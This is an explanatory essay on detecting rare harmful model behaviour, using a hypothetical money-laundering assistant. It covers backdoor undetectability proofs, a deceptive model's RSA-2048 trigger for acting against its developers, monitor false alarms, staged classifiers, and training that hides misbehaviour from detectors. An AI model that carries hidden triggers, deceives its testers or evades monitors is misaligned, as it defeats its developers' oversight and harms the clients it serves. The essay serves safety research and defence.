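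This answer is better than a limited budget because it gives a reason to treat the two facts differently. It is less clear that it would work for the assistant, whose behaviour depends on its clients, other banks and the law as well as its own computations. Christiano acknowledges that separating facts about the world from facts about the network still takes real work. He thinks researchers could test his answer fairly quickly once they can explain networks that deal only with computations, such as running a computer program. If ARC fails, he expects it will probably fail at explaining those networks.

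## Are some harmful triggers impossible to detect?

ARC may fail to explain these networks only because nobody has found the right method yet. But for some detection problems, computer scientists have proved that no practical method works in every case if certain widely held assumptions are true. These proofs concern the worst case, often one that a skilled adversary has arranged. How much they matter for the laundering assistant depends on how closely its trigger resembles such a case.

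### Why exact failure rates are out of reach

The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that accurately calculating how often a program outputs 1 is at least NP-hard, even if each run of the program is fast. A fast method that worked for every program would also give fast solutions to a large family of other problems, including many in scheduling and route planning, that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Random sampling does not solve this problem, because it misses very rare failures.

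A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose the assistant launders money only when five yes-or-no facts about a request meet three conditions:

- Fact 1 is true, fact 3 is false, or fact 4 is true.
- Fact 2 is false, fact 3 is true, or fact 5 is false.
- Fact 2 is true, fact 4 is false, or fact 5 is true.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any combination of facts can meet a list of conditions like these. It is hard to solve, and counting the combinations that meet the conditions is harder.

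If each fact is true half the time, each condition fails for only one of the eight combinations of its three facts, so it holds with probability 7/8. If the conditions were independent, all three would hold with probability (7/8)³, or about 67%. The actual probability is 62.5%, since 20 of the 32 combinations meet all three. The estimate is a little too high because no two of these conditions can fail together. For example, the first fails only when fact 3 is true, and the second only when fact 3 is false.

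For C conditions, the estimate is (7/8)^C, which is quick to calculate. Checking every combination soon becomes impossible, since 300 facts have about 10⁹⁰ combinations. But the estimate can be far too low when many conditions depend on the same fact. If 100 conditions all hold whenever fact 1 is true, the estimate is (7/8)^100, or about 1.6 in a million, but the real rate is at least 50%. The estimate can also be too high. For eight conditions on the same three facts, it is 34%, but the conditions can rule out all eight combinations, which makes the real rate zero.

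The Alignment Research Center describes ways to correct for such structure. One makes a separate estimate for each possible number of true facts and then averages the estimates, which helps when true facts satisfy most of the conditions. Another uses regression to combine estimates based on individual facts. It has a lower average error over random formulas but can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. Each correction handles one kind of structure, and no fast method handles every kind if the hardness assumption is right.

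### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave when an input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether the buyer of a model can detect a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans, then checks the model's accuracy on its own data. A dishonest company could keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, and could sell this service to applicants.

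Suppose the bank can only submit applications and see the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the supplier can add a backdoor to any model so that no efficient search will find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. Much of online security depends on the same assumption.

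Letting the bank read the weights and the training data does not always help it find a backdoor. In two simple kinds of network, a supplier can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, and no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting model from a clean one. The proof of this assumes that certain other problems are hard to solve, such as some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers use to design encryption.

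These networks are far simpler than a language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, whereas nobody has a formula for the weights of a pre-trained model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports experiments in which defences that inspect the weights failed to stop a backdoor in modern networks. But it does not fully prove that the backdoor is undetectable, and says such a proof would probably require a mathematical description of trained weights.

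*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the theory to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random compression of the input, the later layers must roughly preserve differences between inputs, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. With enough compression, the backdoored and clean models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power barely helps to tell them apart. The backdoor's owner can change any input into a different one that gets almost the same output. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, nobody else can efficiently find any pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

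A company that can't find a backdoor may still be able to remove its effects. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. One of its examples is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round at a fixed limit as a clock does, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers. Each of the three requests has about a 15% chance of getting a wrong answer, so the result is wrong at most about 45% of the time. A majority vote over many choices of u is therefore almost always right.

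Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar guarantees for machine learning when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions. These guarantees would not help much with the assistant, because whether a series of transfers hides a crime probably can't be approximated by such a simple function. Without such a function, the company could not work out the right answer for one client by combining the assistant's answers for other, randomly chosen clients.

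### Checking each input as it arrives

The company does not have to decide in advance whether the assistant has a backdoor. It could instead check each request as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender, using functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution of inputs D and an original function f from an agreed class of functions.
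2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and must say which. The defender can read the function's full description and run it on random inputs from D.

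The defender has a chance only because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger too, they could take two functions that disagree on a single input and use either one as the original, and the defender would have no way to tell which it was.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class, and otherwise cannot. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of weights.

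The winning strategy is to train a fresh copy of the model on random inputs and the suspect model's answers to them. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which the backdoor changed the answer, so the copy learns the original behaviour. The defender trains many copies on different samples, lets them vote on the input in question, and flags it if most of them disagree with the suspect model. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, the bound in the proof gives these figures:

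| Share of inputs the backdoor changes (ε) | Training inputs for each copy | Guaranteed chance of a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 200,000 | 50%, the same as guessing |
| 1 in 100 million | 20 million | 85% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 200 million | 98.5% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 2 billion | 99.85% |

Rarer triggers are easier to catch in this game, because the copies can train on more data without learning the backdoor. The assistant's trigger, at one in a million, is too common for the guarantee to apply, and for a model with billions of weights, ε would have to be even smaller. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that this is not a serious problem. If developers train a model on about as many examples as it has weights, a trigger that common would come up repeatedly, and training would remove the behaviour.

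Unscored harm, by contrast, would survive training no matter how often the trigger appeared. The fresh copies might then also learn to launder money, and vote that nothing was wrong.

Limited computing power weakens the defender, because the general version of the voting strategy takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn any function in the class from examples, the defender can use it to train the copies, which makes the defence efficient. But for Boolean circuits of reasonable size, which can express roughly what neural networks can, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. This holds even though the defender has the complete circuit and the input that may be the trigger.

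The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which cryptographers almost universally believe. It also assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, which means scrambling programs so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs that behave identically. Researchers have shown how to do this under well-studied assumptions, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes it as still impractical.

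Some classes of function can be defended with much less computation. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and gives the answer at the end of the branch the input reaches. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million reaches an endpoint 30 or more tests deep. A backdoor that changes very few answers must be at the end of a long branch, so the defender can flag any input that reaches one. The proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely. Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it uses how the function computed its answer, and they suspect that similar defences exist for other classes.

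But they also give an example of a backdoor that leaves no such sign, a logical formula that gives the wrong answer on a single input. On random inputs, every step of the formula receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so no individual step looks unusual when the trigger arrives. The defender would have to rewrite the formula to expose the rare combination. Detectors that look for unusual activity inside a neural network could have the same problem, much as the company's check fails when it looks at one transfer at a time.

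### The factors of a published number

In all these results, the trigger exists from the start and someone could in principle supply it to the model. Christiano has also described a trigger that no tester could supply. It is the pair of prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has been able to factor. Suppose a model behaves well until someone shows it the two factors, and then acts against its developers. The model can check the factors in a fraction of a second by multiplying them together.

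For a deceptive model, seeing the factors would be a reliable sign that it was not in an ordinary test, because a red team could not produce them, although it could forge a newspaper from 2032. A random guess would succeed less than once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts, so even a perfect method of low probability estimation would report a rate of practically zero for any input distribution that developers could write down today. Matolcsi points out that training the model to lower such an estimate would have almost no effect, because the signal would be far too weak.

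But the trigger also has disadvantages for the model. It might not appear for decades, and the developers would probably have replaced the model by then. It would also work only if the factors reached the model once someone found them. To act sooner, the model would need a more ordinary sign, which testers would have a better chance of imitating.

A monitor that checks inputs as they arrive would receive the factors at the same moment as the model, so it would not need to have factored the number itself. It might detect that a part of the network had become active for the first time, or that the model had inferred it was no longer in training. Christiano and colleagues think this kind of defence could work against deceptive alignment, but they have few examples of mechanistic defences and none for neural networks.

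### What it means to know as much as the model

The Alignment Research Center's more general reply to the hardness results is that its estimates don't have to be accurate for every possible program, as long as they use whatever information the model, or the process that trained it, contains about when the model will cause a catastrophe.

Suppose the assistant launders money whenever a request encodes a solution to a particular 3-SAT problem with C conditions. If the conditions are random, nobody can efficiently calculate exactly how often this happens. But the average rate over all random problems with C conditions is exactly (7/8)^C, so that is a reasonable estimate for one of them. The model has no better information either, so it cannot be relying on a higher rate.

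If training selected a list with many solutions, (7/8)^C could be far too low. But the training process must then have used some information to select the list, with a limited amount of computation. The Center takes this as proof that an equally efficient process could use the same information to make a better estimate. The same standard would apply to the factoring trigger. Developers would not need to know the factors, but their estimate would have to reflect the model's prediction that someone will eventually find them.

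Matolcsi's earlier objection applies here. Either the standard is unclear, or it requires getting a scheming model to reveal a probability it uses when planning, which is the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

The Center's reply shows that NP-hardness alone is not a reason to give up, because a developer never has to estimate the rate for an arbitrary program. But outside toy cases, nobody has said precisely what the estimator has to achieve instead. We know what information went into selecting the list in the 3-SAT example, but the information that went into selecting a language model's weights is spread over trillions of words of training text and an enormous number of small weight changes, and no one has defined what it would mean to use all of it.

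### Triggers that nobody planted

Most of these proofs involve an adversary who controls the finished model or the random numbers used to train it, and ordinary training has no such adversary. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies a case much closer to ordinary training, in which the rule for recognising the trigger can reach the model only through the labels on its training examples.

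Kaneko proves that if a model can learn a trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender can learn it too. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and recognise the trigger equally well. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples therefore can't be trained into the model this way.

To test this, Kaneko trained four language models to give a fixed response to certain sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the sequence, the models distinguished new triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy. Defenders who trained on the same number of labelled sequences reached 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, the models and the defenders both stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing. The models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned the rule.

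The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of up to ten phrases that all had to appear in the prompt. Kaneko had the defender use an existing search method to find likely triggers in the backdoored model. With one or two phrases, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed. The company would have similar trouble finding labelled examples. If the assistant learned from 1,000 cases to launder money, collecting another 1,000 would take about a billion requests if one request in a million were such a case.

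For unscored harm, the company's training records already contain those 1,000 cases, so it needs only an investigator who can recognise them. The theorem doesn't cover most unsampled harm, because it applies only to triggers that the model learns from labelled cases in training. For example, a model may generalise badly to a new kind of client that was never in its labelled data. A deceptive model could also choose the factors of RSA-2048 as its trigger by reasoning, without any labelled examples.

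Inputs that are hard to find can also exist in models that nobody has tampered with. Bogdanov and colleagues show that honestly trained networks of the kind they study contain pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, and that no efficient search can find them. But if ordinary clients produced such pairs more than rarely, a company could find them by testing a large sample of requests.

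The same reasoning applies to the laundering assistant. If one ordinary request in a million sets off the laundering, a few million random requests will probably include a case, however well hidden the trigger is in the network. Computational hardness therefore can't stop a company from finding a case if it is willing to run that many tests, though the company would still have to recognise the laundering. The hardness results matter much more if the trigger requires a key that someone holds, or depends on an event that has not happened yet.

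Deceptive alignment is the most worrying example of a model that waits to cause harm, and the backdoor game represents it imperfectly. A deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's reasoning about whether it is being tested, so the trigger is not random. The Alignment Research Center therefore doubts that the voting defence would work, since freshly trained copies could become deceptive for the same reasons as the original. It thinks ordinary training is very unlikely to produce the precise scrambling used in the circuit proof. But trained networks are already hard for people to understand, and a trigger might be hidden well enough without any cryptography.

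Unlike the defender in the game, developers can observe all of training. In the circuit proof, anyone with the secret key used to build the original function could easily detect the trigger, and full training records might give developers as much information about a deceptive model. Christiano and colleagues do not know whether these records would be enough to make detection practical, and they propose studying versions of the game in which the defender learns more about how the function was made.

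## What should be done with a flag, and what do false alarms cost?

A company can use a detector that isn't guaranteed to work in every case, but it has to decide what to do when the detector flags something. If the behaviour is very rare, most flags will be false alarms, even from an excellent detector.

Suppose the laundering assistant handles 100 million requests, 100 of which involve laundering. A detector that catches 95% of these cases and flags 0.1% of harmless requests would raise 95 true flags and about 100,000 false alarms, so about one flag in 1,050 would be true. An investigator who spent a week on each flag would need more than 1,900 years to investigate them all.

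A flag multiplies the odds of harm by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. Here the detection rate is 0.95 and the false alarm rate is 0.001, so a flag raises the odds 950-fold, from about one to a million to about 950 to a million. Precision, the share of flags that are true, therefore depends as much on how rare the harm is as on how good the detector is.

| False alarm rate | False flags in 100 million uses | Share of flags that are true |
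|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 million | 1 in 10,500 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 1 in a million | 100 | About half |

Catching all 100 cases instead of 95 would add only five true flags, whereas halving the false alarm rate would remove 50,000 false ones. A high AUROC can hide how many flags are false. The detector in the example has an AUROC of at least 0.949, higher than the best average in the experiments on quirky models, yet 99.9% of its flags are false.

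The false alarm rate is easy to measure. Almost every request is harmless, so the share of ordinary requests that a detector flags is a good estimate. If the company ran the detector on three million ordinary requests and found no false flags, it could conclude by the 3/n rule that the rate is below about one in a million. The detection rate is much harder to measure, because measuring it requires known cases of laundering.

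How much precision the company needs depends on what it wants to learn. To find out whether the assistant ever launders money, the company needs only one confirmed case. If it investigated flagged accounts in random order, it would find a case after about 1,050 accounts on average, which would take 20 investigators a year. Without the detector, it would have to investigate about a million accounts.

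### What happens to a bank's alerts

Banks already face this problem. GAO (2020), the audit office of the US Congress, examined the costs of anti-money-laundering rules at 11 banks. One of them, with $501 million to $600 million in assets, reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018. These led to 60 investigations and nine reports of suspicious activity to the government, which is about 0.1% of the number of alerts.

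That bank spent an estimated $4,088 on staff and outside help for each report it filed, including the cost of alerts that led nowhere. This is about $5 per alert, so staff can hardly have spent more than a few minutes on most of them. On average, the banks spent about 83% of their suspicious activity reporting costs on monitoring and investigating alerts, and about 7% on completing and filing reports.

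Estimates for the whole industry are lower but still high. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) reports that over 90% of alerts are false, and *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) reports that the share can exceed 98%. Both figures come from earlier work. They also depend on what counts as false, since an alert that a reviewer closed may have pointed to a crime the reviewer missed.

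Many reports also have no criminal consequences. In *AI Generated Money Laundering Alerts as Probable Cause in Criminal Law?*, Leffer and Sommerer (2024) report that German banks and other businesses sent about 340,000 reports to the national financial intelligence unit. The unit passed about 52,000 of them to prosecutors, and there were about 1,100 indictments or judgments. The paper puts the share with criminal consequences at 0.5%, but its own counts give about 0.3%.

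Businesses can face heavy fines for failing to report, so they have good reason to report too much. Germany had about 60,000 reports in 2017. Its intelligence unit now examines only reports with particular risk characteristics, so it could miss real cases. False alarms can therefore waste investigators' time and reduce the number of crimes they find.

The laundering that banks look for is also much more common than the assistant's. In 2025, the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, run jointly with the Bank of England, tested detectors on simulated data from 1.8 million accounts. It made 1% of accounts and 0.04% of transactions illicit, proportions it expected to be realistic. Even the transaction rate is 400 times the assistant's rate of one in a million.

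When the simulated banks flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts, they found 44% of the illicit ones. They flagged about as many accounts as were illicit, so roughly 44% of the flags were correct, and they wrongly flagged about 0.6% of the legitimate accounts. If only one account in a million had been illicit, the same detection and false alarm rates would have produced about 13,000 false flags for every true one.

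### Staged checking

A company can tolerate many more false alarms if a flag only triggers another check. In staged checking, a fast detector screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a slow evaluator. For the assistant, the detector could send its 100,095 flagged requests to a trusted weaker model that spends an hour on each. That would take about 100,000 hours of computing, compared with 100 million hours to review every request.

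If the weaker model also catches 95% of laundering and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, it will pass on about 90 true cases and 100 false ones. The investigator could examine all of them in less than four years, and four investigators could do it in one year.

But this calculation assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. Both might wrongly flag an unusual but lawful business. If the weaker model cleared only 90% of the false flags, the investigator would receive about 10,000 false cases instead of 100. Any laundering that the first detector misses also never reaches the weaker model.

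Anthropic has developed a staged system that screens for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its classifiers learn from artificial examples based on written rules, which the company calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

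*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced both figures. In the final system, a probe on the main model's activations screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller language model. The system then combines the two scores. The probe adds almost no compute. In an example with openly available models, a probe needed about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate model needed about 8 billion.

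The table compares this system with three others that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious bypass is an attack that got harmful answers to more than five of the red team's eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | Share of real queries refused | Serious bypasses per million red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate checks on prompts and replies | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
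| One classifier that reads each reply with its prompt | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two stages, both using language models | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Staging greatly reduced the computation the system needed without raising its refusal rate above the earlier design's. The bypass figures are less certain because they come from 13, 2, 5 and 1 successful attacks, which are too few to rank the last three systems. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, in which a lightweight filter recognises dangerous topics and calls a more compute-intensive classifier only when necessary.

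The 0.05% refusal rate isn't exactly a false alarm rate, because some of the refused queries may have been real attempts at misuse. At the same rate, though, almost all of the assistant's flags would be false alarms, since the company would get 50,000 flags from 100 million requests and at most 100 could be true. The rate would have to be about 500 times lower for half the flags to be true, so even this system would need an investigator or another automated check to review its flags.

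Banks have tried staging too. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) added a model that sorts the alerts raised by a bank's fixed rules. The model removed 80% of the false alerts and kept more than 90% of the true ones. If 970 of every 1,000 alerts were false to begin with, reviewers would have about 220 left to check. Of these, 194 would still be false, and up to three of the 30 true alerts would be lost.

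The only way to learn about those lost cases is to review some of the alerts the model rejects. The bank described in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* automatically closes the lowest-scoring alerts, but a dedicated team evaluates them afterwards. The company would need a similar team to review requests that its lightweight detector clears.

### Blocking, reviewing, labelling and retraining

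Blocking a flagged output prevents the harm immediately. Whether the company can tolerate the false alarms depends on what the client gets instead. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested an extreme case. One model added a sentence to short stories, and a classifier blocked any sentence that seemed to describe a character being injured. The classifier also blocked about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but the story model then wrote a replacement. People preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

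A financial assistant can't replace a client's rent payment with a different payment. It might be able to draft another plan, but each new attempt is another chance for the detector to miss a harmful one. Suppose a client wants to launder money, every plan the assistant drafts for this client is a laundering scheme, and the detector has an independent 5% chance of missing each one. With three attempts, the chance that at least one scheme gets through is about 14%. With 100 attempts, the limit Ziegler and colleagues used for their stories, it is 99.4%. The company should therefore allow very few attempts before it calls in a person.

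If the company sends a flagged request for review, it can hold the transfer until someone has checked the request. A false alarm then delays the client and takes some staff time. A review after the transfer can only limit later harm. The company can decide how many cases to review and take that many from the top of the detector's list.

Reviews also produce labels that can improve the next version of the detector. The BIS Innovation Hub found that detectors trained on confirmed cases worked far better than those trained without labels, and that banks would have to keep reporting what they learned about flagged accounts. Even a false alarm is useful, because it provides an example of a harmless request that looks suspicious. These labels come only from highly ranked cases, so the company would also need to label some clients the detector rates as safe.

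Only retraining changes what the assistant does, and it is also where false alarms can do the most lasting damage. If the company penalised the assistant for every flag, about 100,000 of the penalties would be for harmless behaviour and 95 for laundering. The assistant would mostly learn to avoid lawful requests that look suspicious. The company should therefore review flags to confirm them before it trains on them.

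### Searching for inputs that cause a catastrophe

A system can be trained on confirmed failures only after someone has found them, and waiting for clients to run into them is dangerous. In his 2016 essay "Learning with Catastrophes", Christiano considered how to train a system that performs well on average but must never do certain things. One approach he discussed was adversarial training, in which a red team tries to find such failures before clients do.

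Ziegler and colleagues tried this with their story classifier. They chose injuries as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe because ordinary people could recognise them. They first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story extracts, then retrained it after each of three rounds of attacks, using the attacks that succeeded. In the first round, contractors wrote sentences describing injuries that the classifier rated as safe. In the second, a language model paraphrased those sentences to produce more. In the third, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

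| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed on ordinary test data | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless sentences blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training made the classifier about twice as hard to fool, but a contractor with the tool could still do it in under half an hour. The ordinary test, with about 100,000 labelled extracts, couldn't detect any improvement because the classifier already missed so few injuries before the training. The remaining failures seemed less serious. The worst in a sample of ten from before the training implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst in a sample from afterwards only hinted that someone's father had died. But when the researchers attacked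 the final classifier themselves, they found failures involving direct injury, so the contractors' examples understated how badly it could fail.

Redwood Research originally aimed to build a system that, as far as its researchers could tell, never produced an injurious sentence, but acknowledges in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that it fell short. This is some evidence against relying on a search for individual failures, though the classifier had only 304 million parameters, and Ziegler and colleagues thought a larger one would do substantially better.

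### Relaxed adversarial training

In 2019, Hubinger set out a version of the idea called relaxed adversarial training. The attacker describes a class of inputs on which the model might cause a catastrophe, rather than having to produce an actual input that causes one. Developers then train the model to make a catastrophe on those inputs less likely. For example, an attacker who can't forge a convincing newspaper from 2032 could still describe what it would contain.

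The Alignment Research Center expects its methods of low probability estimation to provide the missing way to score such a description. The attacker would propose a distribution of inputs, the estimator would calculate the chance of a catastrophe on it, and the attacker would adjust the distribution to raise that chance. The developers would adjust the model's weights to lower it. With the Center's simplest method, which approximates each layer with a bell curve, the attacker would search for the averages and covariances that give the highest estimate. A list of specific inputs wouldn't help if nobody knows an input that makes the model fail, because the failure rate on the list would be zero.

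Estimating very small probabilities could let developers train against a failure they have never seen. In the example of the diamond in the vault, developers have no cases of sophisticated camera tampering to train on. But even a skilled tamperer might have a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting caught. If developers could estimate that chance, they could train the model to reduce it. The Center hopes the model would then protect the cameras, even against kinds of tampering that never came up in training.

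Matolcsi thinks relaxed adversarial training is promising, and that researchers could usefully test it with much simpler tools than the Center wants to build. He worries that the more ambitious version needs a very reliable estimate, because training will otherwise exploit its errors. In the vault example, a model can lower its chance of getting caught, and therefore the estimate, either by not tampering or by tampering more skilfully.

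Cunningham and colleagues mention two simpler methods from 2024, short-circuiting and latent adversarial training, which train a language model with a loss that depends on its internal activity. In latent adversarial training, the attacker changes the model's activations directly, without having to find an input that would produce the change, and the developers train the model to behave well despite it. But no real input may produce those activations, so the developers could train the model against failures that can't happen.

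### Does training remove the behaviour or only its signs?

Money laundering shows how people can respond to a detector. US banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, and *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* notes that launderers may split large sums into smaller ones, so that the laundering continues without triggering these reports. Banks then learned to look for split deposits, which made up most of the suspicious activity reports at one bank that GAO studied.

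Training a model against a detector can have the same effect without any intention to deceive. Training rewards whatever lowers the detector's score, so the assistant could learn either to stop laundering or to do it in a way the detector doesn't recognise. Experiments have produced both results, including models that kept misbehaving after the signs their monitor relied on had disappeared. Developers face the same problem when they optimise a model against a reward model.

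Suppose the detector catches 95 of the 100 cases of laundering, and the company then trains the assistant until the detector flags none. Training may have removed those 95 cases and left the other five, or it may have taught the assistant to do all its laundering in ways the detector misses, leaving 100 cases. The detector flags nothing in either situation, so the company can't use it to distinguish between them.

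A detector that the company kept out of training could show whether training had reduced the laundering or only hidden it. If it catches 60% of laundering, including 60% of the cases that the other detector misses, it would find about three cases after successful training and about 60 after training that only hid the laundering. It could therefore be more informative than the other, better detector, as long as someone investigated its flags to remove false alarms.

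This works only if the two detectors have different blind spots. Ziegler and colleagues found that attacks on their final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so keeping one of those versions out of training would have added little protection. Cunningham and colleagues had more success. Their probe and a separate classifier gave less similar scores to a set of attacks than two separate classifiers did, even though all were trained on similar data.

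That difference might make a probe a good detector to keep out of training. Another reason to keep it out is that training changes the weights that produce the activations, so it could shift the activations a probe uses while leaving the output the same. With a detector that scores outputs, training has to change the output for the model to pass. The new output may still be dishonest, but the model can't pass in the easiest way that changes nothing a client would notice, which is to shift only the activations.

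A detector can also influence training by accident. Suppose the company uses its second detector only to block transfers, but keeps training the assistant on client satisfaction. Clients dislike blocked transfers, so the assistant gets better scores for plans that the detector lets through. To prevent this, the company would have to leave blocked requests out of its training data, or at least remove the effect of the block on the client's rating.

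Repeated testing has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose one training run in 100 produces an assistant whose laundering the second detector misses, and the detector catches the laundering in the other 99. If the company discards every assistant that fails and trains another, it has an 18% chance of accepting one whose laundering is hidden within 20 runs, and will eventually accept one if it keeps going. After a failed test, the company would do better to look for the cause, such as the check that covers only one transaction at a time, than to train another assistant in the same way.

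Keeping a detector out of training also has drawbacks. The assistant may continue to do things that the detector could have helped to train away, and the company has to rely on blocking and review to stop them. The two detectors may also need separate labels so that they don't both miss the same cases. With only 95 confirmed cases, an even split would leave each detector with fewer than 50 examples of laundering to learn from.
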